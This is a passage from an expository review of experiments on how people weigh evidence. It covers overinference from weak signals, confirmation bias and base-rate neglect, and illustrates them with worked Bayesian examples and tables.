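| 50% (with 45% and 35%) | 0.28 | 0 |
| 45% | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| 35% | −0.66 | −0.94 |

Squares from 50% sources pulled choices towards their colour in all five experiments. Sources that were usually wrong had much less effect than equally informative sources that were usually right, and the 45% sources had almost none. The last column suggests that these are largely the same error. If every square pulls people slightly towards its colour, whatever its label, the pull adds to the effect of a 55% source and nearly cancels that of a 45% source. With the pull removed, the two sources have almost the same effect (0.38 and 0.36). The pull accounts for more than half, but not all, of the gap between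 the 65% and 35% sources.

Part of the remainder may come from the effort of reversing each prediction. In the experiment with only wrong and useless sources, people gave the first square 31% less weight than the last, compared with 11% less when the informative sources were usually right. Ota and colleagues suggest that reversing predictions takes up working memory, so people forget the earlier ones.

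Ota and colleagues also estimated how reliable each participant in effect took each label to be. The estimates were 54% to 62% for the 50% sources, 62% to 73% for the 55% sources, and 82% to 91% for the 65% sources. These figures suggest large overinference, but they depend on the assumption that someone who is 70% sure of blue chooses blue 70% of the time. If a participant instead always chose the more likely colour, small differences in the evidence could sharply change her choices, and the model would overestimate her trust in the sources. Ota and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Their conclusion that 50% sources have a positive effect doesn't depend on the assumption.

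Repeated exposure to a colour may make it more attractive, which could explain why people follow a source even after learning that it is right only half the time. They may also find it hard to believe that a source is uninformative, since speakers in ordinary conversation usually mean to be informative. Or they may use the 50% sources to break ties when the other evidence is balanced. This would not reduce their accuracy, and in four of the five experiments people who relied more on 50% sources were not significantly less accurate.

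In two of the experiments, participants rated how much sources of a given reliability had influenced their choice. They rated 50% sources as more influential when more of those sources' squares matched the colour they had chosen. This fits deliberate tie-breaking better than an unnoticed influence, though participants could also have inferred the influence from seeing that the squares matched their choice.

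### Learning from doubtful feedback

People in the colour task judged each set of predictions afresh. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez et al., 2025) studied how people learn over many trials when the feedback may be false. In the main study, 204 participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the result themselves. Instead, one of three computerised agents reported it, and a star rating showed whether that agent told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Participants' bonuses depended on the true results, so they had an incentive to ignore the 50% agent.

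Vidal-Perez and colleagues measured learning by how much more often people repeated a choice after a reported win than after a reported loss. The effect was 1.41 in log-odds for the fully truthful agent, 0.49 for the 75% agent and 0.25 for the 50% agent. Someone who knew the machines' payout rates and was working out which machine was better should give a report from the 75% agent a little under half the weight, in log-odds, of one from the truthful agent, and should ignore the 50% agent. By this rough comparison, participants gave the 75% agent somewhat too little weight relative to the truthful one, and the 50% agent too much. Learning from the 50% agent's random feedback made their choices less accurate.

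They also learned more from the truthful agent than Bayesian models predicted, particularly when the previous report on the same pair of machines had come from a less credible agent. Vidal-Perez and colleagues interpret this as a contrast effect, in which good information stands out more next to poor information. If they are right, the weight people give a source depends partly on how credible the other sources are, although under Bayes' rule this should not affect the likelihood ratio of a truthful report.

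People learned from wins reported by unreliable agents but largely disregarded the losses those agents reported. For the truthful agent, a reported win raised the tendency to choose a machine by 1.83, and a reported loss lowered it by 1.25. For the 75% agent the figures were 0.85 and 0.14, and for the 50% agent 0.61 and roughly zero. Participants could dismiss any loss reported by an agent who sometimes lied as a lie.

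This tilt was larger for the less reliable agents only when measured relative to the total amount of learning. The difference between the two effects was about the same for all three agents, between 0.58 and 0.71. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues divided each participant's difference by the combined size of the two effects, the average was 0.17 for the truthful agent, 0.41 for the 75% agent and 0.39 for the 50% agent. Simulations with a habit of repeating choices regardless of feedback, and no real tilt, also produced a larger relative tilt for the less reliable agents, but the increase was smaller than among the participants.

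An earlier study by the same researchers, with 104 participants, gave partly different results. It used four agents who told the truth 50%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the time. People again learned more from better sources, but there was no evidence that they learned from the 50% agent. The tilt towards good news was larger for weak sources on both measures. The researchers suggest that the main study was more demanding because participants had to keep track of three pairs of machines at once, rather than one pair at a time. They also never told participants that feedback which is false half the time is random, and some may not have worked it out. That can't fully explain the effect of useless sources, because Ota and colleagues did tell their participants and still found one.

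People can ignore useless evidence when it comes alone. In a card experiment described below, a few problems had two decks with the same composition, so a drawn card gave no information about which deck it came from. The card was the participants' only evidence, and in 96% of these cases they kept their estimate at exactly 50%.

### Rough estimates of strength

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) offer a general explanation for why the weight people give evidence varies too little with its strength. People usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would treat all evidence as moderately strong, and so would infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Someone with a rough estimate should still adjust it towards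 a moderate value, as with any imprecise measurement, and would then make the same errors, but smaller ones.

They define the strength S of a signal as the size of its log likelihood ratio, ignoring direction. In the version of the model that they fit to data, both the strengths people meet and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Average perceived strength is then

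perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. It is the variance of true strengths, on the logarithmic scale, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. With perfect estimates β is 1 and the bias disappears. The constant k depends on what strength people expect before they look closely. Overinference turns to underinference at the strength where the perceived and true values are equal.

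The theory applies only when people know which way the evidence points. When they are unsure, they should move their estimate towards no change, and the model generally predicts underinference. This may help explain the weak effect of Ota's 35% sources, whose predictions participants had to reverse.

To test the model, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, in mirror-image proportions, and the card's suit matched the deck's more common suit between 50.5% and 95.3% of the time. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to calculate. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and on average they treated stronger signals as stronger. The estimates were 0.76 for β and 0.88 for k, which puts the switch at a reliability of 64%. The table shows what the fitted curve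 implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| Reliability of the signal | Weight relative to Bayes' rule | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.61 | 53% |
| 55% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 60% | 1.09 | 61% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

The overinference is large as a proportion but small in percentage points. For the weakest signals, people responded as if the evidence were more than twice as strong as it was, but the correct answer is about 50.5%, so anyone who says 51% has doubled its weight. The excess on the fitted curve is at most about 1.5 points, whereas the shortfall at 95% is 7 points. A single weak signal therefore causes little error, but a run of them could cause more if people overweight each one.

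In a follow-up with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior by using two, three or four decks. The pattern was stronger, with a β of 0.61, and the switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 68%. Allowing for base-rate neglect made little difference. People with a prior of one-third overreacted to weak signals in much the same way, so a preference for round numbers near 50% doesn't explain the pattern.

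These experiments help explain why earlier studies found so much underinference. In the papers that Benjamin reviewed, no experiment with a single symmetric signal used a reliability below 60%, so researchers had hardly tested the weak signals that lead to overinference. For stronger signals, the results of Augenblick and colleagues match those of the earlier studies.

Johnson's findings also fit this pattern. When a 60% reliable agent reports one more ball of one colour than of the other, the correct odds can't exceed 1.5 to 1, the same as for a 60% signal, whatever the urns contain. The soldiers' odds were too extreme in these problems, but too low when the agents were reliable and the surplus of one colour was large.

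Other evidence supports the idea that imprecise estimates cause the bias. The bias was stronger among people whose weights varied more from problem to problem, among those who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking, and in the early rounds, before people had practised. These are correlations, and theories based on attention can predict a similar pattern, as a later section explains.

### Strength and weight

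Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a related account in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme or striking it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is its strength, and how well the writer knows the candidate contributes to its weight. (The S of Augenblick and colleagues combines strength and weight.) Griffin and Tversky argued that people form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight. If so, people would be overconfident after a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate, and underconfident after mild praise from someone who knows her well.

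Johnson's soldiers did something similar when they worked out odds as if a report were true and then reduced them too little. Griffin and Tversky's evidence came mostly from samples, such as a series of coin tosses, where the proportion of heads is the strength and the number of tosses contributes to the weight. As an earlier section described, people gave less extreme answers for larger samples even when the correct answer was 77% for every sample.

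The two accounts make different predictions about sample size. If people only misjudge overall strength, one card should have the same effect as several cards that together have the same likelihood ratio. Augenblick and colleagues tested this and found, as Griffin and Tversky had, that people reacted less to several cards than to one. The reduction was about the same at every level of strength. So neglect of sample size appears to be a separate error, which adds to the tendency to treat all signals as moderately strong.

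Griffin and Tversky also found that people inferred too much from very small samples, such as three heads in three tosses. Later work doesn't support this as a general rule. A single signal is the smallest possible sample, yet people underweighted the evidence in the single-signal problems that Benjamin pooled, giving it an average weight of 0.70. Augenblick and colleagues found that people inferred too much from a single card only when the card was weak evidence. People may therefore infer too much from a small sample when each observation is weak evidence.

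### Basketball and market prices

The card problems resemble a mathematics exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. The fans read about a professional game with 2 minutes and 40 seconds left in one of its four quarters, and learned each team's true chance of winning at that point. They then revised this chance after each of four possessions, in which a team scored or missed. A basket near the end of the game is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The researchers took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from too much to too little around the third quarter.

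Nobody knows the correct probabilities outside an experiment, so the researchers tested real markets using a property of Bayesian beliefs that doesn't require them. If beliefs follow Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty.

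We can check this with the engineer from the first section. She starts at 80%, where her uncertainty is 0.16, and moves to 90% or 63% depending on what the 70% reliable inspector says. Her expected movement, which is the squared change in her belief averaged over the two possible reports, is 0.017, the same as her expected fall in uncertainty. If she gave his report twice its proper weight, she would move to 96% or 42%. Her expected movement would then be 0.069, but her expected fall in uncertainty would be only 0.041. Movement greater than the fall in uncertainty is therefore a sign of overinference, and movement smaller than the fall is a sign of underinference.

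Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events in soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football. Betting odds imply a probability that a team will win, and news during the game generally becomes stronger evidence as the end approaches. In all five sports, movement was greater than the fall in uncertainty early in the game and smaller later on. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans.

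They found the same pattern in about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These prices imply probabilities for the index's value on a fixed future date. Far from that date, daily news carries little information about the final value, but the implied probabilities moved back and forth as though the news were more informative. Within two weeks of the date, they moved no more than the fall in uncertainty warranted, and sometimes less.

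The market results are weaker evidence about inference than the experiments. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, although the pattern in the options data remained after adjusting for risk. Base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement, and prices alone can't show which error caused it. The reversal near the end is harder to explain by an error that is always in the same direction.

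## Do people give extra weight to evidence that supports what they believe?

In most of the experiments described so far, the two hypotheses started out equally likely, so people had no existing opinion for the evidence to support or contradict. People who already lean one way may treat a report that supports their view as stronger evidence than an equally reliable report against it. This is the prior-biased inference defined earlier. Psychologists usually call it confirmation bias, but that term also covers other habits, such as looking for evidence that supports one's view and remembering it better.

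### Favouring the evidence or overweighting the prior

Someone who clings to an opinion may be giving too much weight to the prior instead of favoring supporting evidence. In Grether's equation, this means that d, the weight on the prior, is above 1. Suppose two engineers are both 80% sure of a leak. One has a d of 1.2 and weighs every report correctly. The other gives her prior the correct weight but gives supporting reports a weight of 1.33 and contrary reports a weight of 0.67.

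| Inspector's reliability and report | Bayes' rule | Overweights her prior | Favours supporting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, either report | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 70%, "leaking" | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 70%, "sound" | 63% | 69% | 69% |
| 90%, "leaking" | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 90%, "sound" | 31% | 37% | 48% |

The two engineers give the same answers when the inspector is 70% reliable. They give different answers when the report is uninformative, because the first engineer still becomes more confident. They also differ when strong evidence contradicts their beliefs, because the second engineer resists it much more than the first.

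When reliability is fixed, favouring supporting reports shifts the log-odds towards the favoured hypothesis by a constant amount, whatever the report says. Someone who exaggerates every opinion by a fixed amount in log-odds would give the same answers. Varying the reliability is a better test than varying the prior, which can help separate the two errors only if we assume that d is the same at every prior.

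How sure people are of a prior also affects how much weight they give it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The computer then picked a square at random, and a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time indicated its colour. Under Bayes' rule, only a person's average estimate of the proportion of white squares should matter, not how sure she is of it. But after the longer look, people gave the prior more weight and the test result less. Chan and colleagues estimated a single weight for all test results, so the effect they found is a reluctance to update in either direction. A researcher who tested only contrary evidence could easily mistake this reluctance for prior-biased inference.

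### Chips that contradict the favoured bag

The best-known evidence of confirmation bias comes from disputes over issues such as capital punishment, where people may have reasons to distrust some of the research. In urn tasks, they have much less reason to distrust the evidence. According to Benjamin, the first direct test was by Pitz, Downing and Reinhold (1967), who tested 30 people using two equally likely bags of chips. The chips matched the bag's main colour 60%, 70% or 80% of the time, and participants saw them in groups of five, ten or twenty.

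People generally inferred less from the chips than Bayes' rule implies, but the shortfall was smaller when the chips supported the bag they already favoured. After a single contrary chip, many people left their estimate unchanged or even raised it, as though the chip had supported their belief. The difference between how much people inferred from supporting and contrary chips grew as they became more confident. People often inferred too much from supporting chips when they were already confident and the chips were only 60% reliable, but too little when the chips were more reliable or the two bags seemed about equally likely.

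Part of this pattern could come from people changing their estimates by a fixed number of percentage points. Benjamin notes that in this experiment, as in Buser and colleagues' study, the size of a revision in percentage points did not depend on the prior. If someone always moves 5 points, the implied weight on a 60% reliable chip is about 0.5 at an even prior. At a prior of 90%, it is 1.84 for a supporting chip and 1.14 for a contrary one. For a supporting chip that is 80% reliable, the weight at a 90% prior is only 0.54. A fixed step can therefore produce overinference in the same cases where Pitz and colleagues found it.

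A fixed step can't explain why people ignored contrary chips or moved their estimates the wrong way. Pitz and colleagues suggested that someone who is fairly sure she has the 80% red bag expects a blue chip now and then, so she doesn't see one as evidence against her view. She is right to expect some blue chips, but drawing one is still four times as likely if she has the other bag.

Geller and Pitz (1968) and Pitz (1969) replicated these findings with people who saw one chip at a time. Pitz also tested whether people were unwilling to report a loss of confidence after committing to an answer. The bias toward supporting evidence appeared when each person's previous estimate stayed on display, and almost disappeared when it was hidden or when people gave only one estimate at the end. This suggests that much of the bias came from what people were willing to report. However, Beach and Wise (1969)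 found that people reached nearly the same final estimates whether they answered after every chip or only at the end.

In two experiments by DuCharme and Peterson (1968), people gave more weight to evidence against what they believed than to evidence for it. The evidence consisted of numbers drawn from bell curves, and one such number can be much stronger evidence than one chip. People may therefore have quickly reached high odds, and Du Charme later found that people with high odds are reluctant to raise them further. This reluctance makes supporting evidence appear to count for less, so the result may not contradict Pitz's.

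### Charness and Dave's experiment

Charness and Dave (2017) ran the main modern test in *Confirmation bias with motivated beliefs*. One urn held seven black balls and three white, and the other held three black and seven white. The computer chose an urn at random, and participants saw six balls drawn from it, each put back before the next draw. After every draw they estimated the probability of each urn, and they earned more for better estimates. Each participant repeated the task ten times.

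After the draws, participants learned which urn it was and played a simple game with a partner. If both played correctly, one partner earned 20 tokens with either urn, while the other earned 25 with the mostly black urn and 30 with the mostly white one. Charness and Dave could therefore compare people who had a stake in which urn it was with people who had none.

They estimated Grether's equation with one extra term for supporting draws and another for contrary draws. According to Benjamin, the basic weights on the evidence and the prior were both below 1, and the extra term was positive for supporting draws and negative for contrary ones. The total weight on a supporting draw was above 1, so by this estimate people gave supporting evidence more weight than Bayes' rule does, as well as more than they gave contrary evidence.

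Yet for every combination of draws except ties, people's average beliefs were closer to 50% than Bayes' rule requires, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *An experiment on confirmation bias* (2017). This is compatible with overweighting supporting evidence because people also gave their priors too little weight. For example, someone at 80% who gives her prior a weight of 0.75 (d) and supporting draws a weight of 1.1 would move to 88% after one supporting draw, while the correct answer is 90%. Underweighting her prior lowers her answer by more than overweighting the draw raises it.

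The weight above 1 is uncertain. All the draws were 70% reliable, so the estimate depends on assuming that d is the same at every prior. If people moved their estimates a fixed distance on the probability scale after each draw, they would also show high weights on supporting draws once they were confident.

Slips in entering estimates could also make people seem to give extra weight to supporting evidence, because slips make the estimated weight on the prior, d, too low. The regression then overestimates the weight people give supporting draws and underestimates the weight they give contrary ones. Suppose everyone follows Bayes' rule but slips reduce the estimated d to 0.9. If the typical prior is 80%, the estimated weights will be 1.16 for supporting draws and 0.84 for contrary draws. Benjamin knows of only two papers that corrected for slips, and Charness and Dave's isn't one of them. The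 correction made little difference in those two, but it could matter more in another experiment.

Charness and Dave found that people with a stake in the answer came closer to Bayes' rule than people without one, but still gave extra weight to draws that supported what they believed. They came closer whether the urn they preferred was likely or unlikely. Charness and Dave think these people simply paid more attention.

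Benjamin found two other tests among sequential experiments in economics, by Eil and Rao (2011) and by Möbius and colleagues. Neither found that people gave extra weight to evidence that supported their beliefs, but the participants were judging their own qualities, such as intelligence, so what they wanted to believe may have affected the results. None of the three experiments found that people gave more weight to contrary evidence.

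### Experiments since 2020

*Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs* (Liu, 2024) used a similar design with 183 people and real facts. Four questions were political, such as whether American unemployment in 2017 was at least a stated figure. The other four were on topics such as the number of visitors to the British Museum. People gave their own prior, then revised it after each of six messages that were right 70% of the time. Liu found that people were biased towards what they already believed and, separately, towards what they wanted to be true, with large differences between individuals.

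In Liu's equation, the bias towards existing beliefs is a term that depends only on the prior, so it is the same whether a message supports or contradicts the belief. Since every message had the same reliability, the result could equally come from people giving too much weight to strong priors. It is evidence that people hold on to their opinions, but it doesn't show that they misjudge the messages.

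*Asymmetric Failure of Bayesian Updating and the Echo Chamber Effect*, a preliminary paper by Cheng, DeJarnette and Wang (2022), examines how people treat evidence that might be irrelevant. Each of 123 students in Taiwan saw a ball from one of two urns and estimated which of two hidden rules that urn followed. Each then saw another student's estimate, which might have been about the same urn or the other one. Disagreement suggests that the other student had a different urn, so Bayes' rule requires some discount for conflicting estimates. But the students were too quick to treat conflicting estimates as irrelevant and agreeing ones as relevant. Among those who received new information, 71% misjudged its source by the standard of Bayes' rule. The task had no political content, so people can dismiss contrary reports too readily even without strong feelings about the question.

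### A model of misread evidence

In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled people who sometimes mistake contrary evidence for supporting evidence. A person in their model at first considers two hypotheses equally likely, then receives a series of independent, equally reliable signals. When a signal goes against the hypothesis she favours, there is a probability q that she misreads it as support. She reads all other signals correctly. She then applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw, unaware of her mistakes.

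Suppose an engineer has no opinion about whether a pump is leaking. She then receives three reports, each 70% reliable: one of "leaking" and two of "sound". Under Bayes' rule, her final probability of a leak is 30%, whatever order the reports arrive in. The table shows her final probability if q is 50%.

| Order of the reports | Possible final probabilities of a leak | Average |
|---|---|---|
| leaking, sound, sound | 93% (a quarter of the time), 70% (a quarter), 30% (half) | 56% |
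| sound, leaking, sound | 30% (half), 7% (half) | 19% |
| sound, sound, leaking | 30% (half), 7% (half) | 19% |

In the first order, "leaking" raises her estimate to 70%. Half the time, she then misreads the first "sound" as "leaking", and her estimate rises to 84%. It then rises to 93% if she also misreads the second "sound", or falls back to 70% if she reads it correctly. If she reads the first "sound" correctly, her estimate returns to 50%, and the second "sound" lowers it to 30%. The early report counts most because it determines which later reports she may misread.

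More evidence may not correct the error. If the pump is sound but she has come to favour a leak, she correctly reads the 30% of reports that say "leaking" and misreads half of the 70% that say "sound". To her, 65% of the reports seem to say "leaking", so her confidence in the wrong answer tends to grow. If the reports continue indefinitely, someone who starts at 50% has a 19% chance of ending up nearly certain of a leak that doesn't exist. If her first report says "leaking", the chance is 57%. For reports with reliability r, this can happen only if q, the share of contrary reports she misreads, is greater than 1 − 1/(2r). That threshold is 17% for reports that are 60% reliable, 29% for 70% and 44% for 90%, so less misreading is needed when the reports are less reliable.

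Rabin and Schrag also argued that an outsider should expect such a person to be overconfident on average, because she has misread some contrary evidence as support. But someone who has only just changed her mind is likely to be underconfident, because she reached her new view despite misreading some of the evidence for it.

In extreme cases the outsider should believe the opposite of what the biased person believes. If signals are 75% reliable and q is 95%, a person who thinks she has seen four signals for a hypothesis and three against it will be 75% sure that it is true. An outsider who knows these totals but not the order of the signals should put the probability at 39%. The person has probably never favoured the other hypothesis, and in that case she read the three contrary signals correctly but may have misread most of the supporting ones. However, a person with such a strong bias will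 rarely perceive such mixed evidence.

*Signal perception and belief updating* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2017) estimated q from an experiment in which 157 students bet on the proportions of two colours on a hidden wheel, first with no information and then after three, six and nine spins. The bets implied that the students missed 65% of the results and misread 17% (q) of the contrary ones they did notice. By these figures, they gave too little weight to both kinds of evidence, with supporting results getting 35% of the weight Bayes' rule prescribes and contrary results about 23%. A q of 17% could trap someone in a false belief only if the evidence were no more than about 60% reliable.

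The model explains why some of Pitz's participants revised their beliefs in the wrong direction after a contrary chip. As Benjamin points out, it can't explain a weight above 1 on supporting evidence, because people in the model read supporting signals correctly. Liu objects that people in experiments usually revise their beliefs in the right direction after contrary evidence, but not far enough. The model may therefore describe average beliefs better than it describes individual revisions.

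### Does early evidence count most?

If people favour evidence that supports their current view, the first signals in a series should influence them more than later ones, which is called a primacy effect. Benjamin lists four experiments from 1967 to 1977 in which early signals counted for more than those in the middle, and one that found no such effect. Other experiments found that the latest signals counted for more than those in the middle, as base-rate neglect predicts. The two effects can occur together, but a typical experiment could show only which was stronger, because it compared a series that began with mostly one colour with the same series reversed.

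In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) varied the position of a single contrary card. Participants drew four cards from one of two decks, in which 60% or 80% of the cards were of the deck's main colour, and gave an estimate after each card. With the 60% decks, the average estimate after three cards was 9 points lower when the contrary card came third than when it came first or second. The averages for first and second place differed by only 0.2 points. Rabin and Schrag's model with a q of 17% predicts that beliefs will be about 7 points higher when the contrary card comes second than when it comes first.

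The large effect of the last card came from a quarter to a third of the participants. They reacted so strongly to a contrary card that they often favoured the wrong deck, then corrected themselves after the next card. Sarnoff notes that Kieren and colleagues (2025) found the same overreaction and correction.

Sarnoff also gave each participant one-card problems with stated priors, so she could compare how the same person responded to the same card, from the same prior, in a series and on its own. Most people changed their estimates more after supporting cards and less after contrary ones in a series than they did in the one-card problems. After a supporting fourth card, estimates averaged 6.9 points higher in the series than in the one-card problems for the 60% decks, and 13.6 points higher for the 80% decks.

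Prior-biased inference doesn't explain the difference between the two tasks, although the pattern looks like it, because that bias depends only on the prior and the new signal, which were the same in both. Sarnoff suggests that people who see a series of cards judge all the cards together instead of revising their last answer. This did not make them overconfident with the 60% decks. After three supporting cards and one contrary card, their answers averaged 68.7%, and the correct answer was 69%.

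Sarnoff's participants could see all the cards they had drawn but not their own earlier estimates. Liu, who did find a bias towards existing beliefs, reminded people of their previous answers. This difference fits Pitz's finding that the bias depended on people being able to see their last estimate, although Sarnoff's and Liu's experiments also differed in other ways.

Cards and chips are also unambiguous, and psychologists generally think that confirmation bias is stronger when people have to interpret the evidence. Benjamin therefore warns that urn tasks may understate the bias. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) studied people choosing financial advisers. Its results support the idea that clients use unclear signals to confirm their first impression of an adviser, and these impressions affected how much clients were willing to pay.

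First impressions appear to affect professionals too. *First Impression Bias* found that stock analysts who began following a company after an especially good year later made optimistic forecasts of its earnings, while those who began after an especially bad year made pessimistic ones. The effect of a bad first year was larger and lasted longer. Analysts gave their earliest and latest experiences more weight than those in between, so both effects from the urn experiments appeared together. However, the early experience may simply have been more memorable, in which case the analysts need not have misread later evidence.

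## When does supporting evidence move people too little, or the wrong way?

In many experiments, people who see supporting evidence end up less confident than Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes less confident than before they saw it. This happens even when they give the evidence extra weight, which should make them too confident. Base-rate neglect, a d below 1 in Grether's equation, explains much of this shortfall.

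### How much weight the prior gets

Kahneman and Tversky made base-rate neglect famous in 1973 with a description of a man called Jack, who is careful, takes no interest in politics and likes mathematical puzzles. Participants judged the chance that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that it came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Because both groups read the same description, Bayes' rule implies that the first group's odds should be 5.4 times the second's, however strongly the description suggests an engineer. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reports average answers of 55% and 50% for Jack and four similar men, so the odds differed by a factor of 1.2. This implies that d, the exponent on the prior odds, was about 0.12.

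Most later estimates are less extreme. Benjamin also estimated d, the weight people give to the prior, from his pooled urn experiments. For experiments in which people saw all the evidence at once, he used the problems with even priors to estimate how strong people thought each sample was, then estimated how much weight they gave to unequal priors. The average d was 0.60, or 0.43 in experiments that paid for accuracy. In experiments where people gave a new estimate after each signal, it was 0.88. The results behind these averages were mixed, with people giving the prior too little weight in five of seven urn experiments that varied it and too much in the other two.

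The gap between 0.60 and 0.88 is smaller than it looks, because the starting prior loses weight with each signal in a series. If d is 0.88, the starting prior's weight is 0.77 after two signals and 0.60 after four.

When people in Kahneman and Tversky's study were given no description, their answers matched the base rates. People therefore understood the prior and neglected it only when they had other information to combine it with. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case at hand. In the cab problem, the share of the city's cabs that are each colour seems to have little to do with this accident. People neglected the base rate much less when they heard instead that one company's cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The neglect also largely disappeared when the witness had only heard an intercom, which 80% of one company's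 cabs and 20% of the other's had, because that evidence is as general as the base rate.

### Why a supporting report can lower a belief

Suppose the engineer is 80% sure of a leak, gives her prior a weight of 0.6 and weighs every report correctly. Her prior log-odds of 1.39 count as only 0.83. An inspector who is right 55% of the time says "leaking", which adds 0.20. She ends with log-odds of 1.03, or 74%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 83%. Her confidence falls because discounting her prior takes away more than the report adds.

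A supporting report raises her confidence only if its log likelihood ratio is larger than (1 − d) times her prior log-odds. If her prior is 80% and d is 0.6, that threshold is 0.55, so a supporting report from any source below about 63.5% reliability will lower her confidence. The table gives this break-even reliability for other priors.

| Prior | Break-even reliability, d = 0.6 | Break-even reliability, d = 0.88 |
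|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 51% |
| 80% | 63.5% | 54% |
| 90% | 71% | 57% |
| 99% | 86% | 63% |

If she also underinfers, the thresholds rise. With a weight of 0.7 on the report, an inspector would have to be 69% reliable for her belief to stay at 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues proved that when d is below 1, any supporting signal short of conclusive will lower a prior that is strong enough. They also showed that for any belief above 50%, some supporting signal is weak enough to lower it. Their example is a disease that 5% of people have and a test that is right 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the base rate completely will think, after a negative result, that she has a 10% chance of being ill, so the reassuring result has doubled her estimate.

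Base-rate neglect usually leaves people less certain than they should be, because most signals agree with a correct prior. In this example of testing for a rare disease, 86% of tests come back negative. Textbook examples make people look rash because they usually involve a surprising signal, such as a positive test.

Neglect also limits how confident someone can become over a long series of reports. With a d of 0.6, an engineer who hears one 70% reliable inspector after another say "leaking" will approach 89% confidence but never pass it, because at that level each new report only makes up for what she discounts from her earlier belief. Benjamin and colleagues point out that someone who is content with what an audience already believes may therefore do better to withhold favourable evidence than to present it.

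### Coins, beads and averages

The clearest sign of the effect comes from an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, though they did not discuss it in these terms. Participants judged whether a coin was the kind that lands heads on 60% of spins or the kind that does so on 40%. They knew the prior probability of each kind and the result of ten spins.

| Heads in ten spins | Correct answer, prior 90% | Median answer, prior 90% | Median answer, prior 50% |
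|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| 7 | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 99% | 93% | 80% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

People were told that a hypothesis was 90% likely, and their median answers fell below 90% after six or seven heads, even though both results favour that hypothesis. Neglect of the prior was only part of the cause, since people with an even prior also gave six heads about half the weight that Bayes' rule does. After adjusting for this underweighting, the answer of 70% after six heads implies a weight on the prior odds, d, of 0.20.

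Averaging, which Birnbaum and Mellers found to describe judgements better than Bayes' rule, would also lower confidence here. But eight heads led people to 80% from an even prior and to 93% from a prior of 90%. An average of 80% and 90% can't be higher than 90%, so people were adding the two pieces of information together to some extent. Averaging fits the weaker samples better than the stronger ones.

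Bar-Hillel's evidence is harder to interpret. She told people that eight urns in ten held 75% blue beads and the other two held 25%, and that three of four beads drawn from one urn were blue. The correct probability that this urn was mostly blue is 97%, but the most common answer, given by 14 of 54 people, was 75%, which is below the prior of 80%. People who ignored the prior but weighed the beads correctly would have answered 90%. Those who said 75% may have repeated a number from the problem or given the proportion of blue beads in the sample.

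A series of signals allows a test that doesn't depend on a stated prior. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022), Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues showed 151 people sequences of eight beads, one bead at a time, from one of two boxes. The boxes were equally likely, and their beads were split 51–49, 60–40 or 90–10 between two colours. People gave an estimate before the first bead and after every bead, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Each sequence was paired with another that showed the same beads in reverse order.

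The order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule, but it matters a lot with even mild neglect of prior beliefs. If five beads from the 60–40 boxes favor the correct box and three count against it, Bayes' rule gives the correct box a probability of 69%. Someone with a d of 0.88 who weighs each bead correctly would finish at 74% if the five supporting beads came last and at 50% if they came first.

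Ashinoff and colleagues found that final estimates were higher when most of the supporting beads came late, and the difference grew as the sequences became more lopsided. As people became more confident, they also moved less in log-odds after a bead that supported their view. In the best-fitting model, this comes entirely from the discounted prior, and all beads from the same pair of boxes have the same weight.

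The order effect is the more robust of the two results, because slips in entering estimates should be as likely for early beads as for late ones. A further study with 91 people in its main sample repeated the findings, although those who held few unusual beliefs outside the laboratory showed the order effect but no reliable difference between supporting and contrary beads. Individuals also varied widely, and some had a d above 1, meaning they changed their estimates more after beads that supported their current view.

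### Priors that people form for themselves

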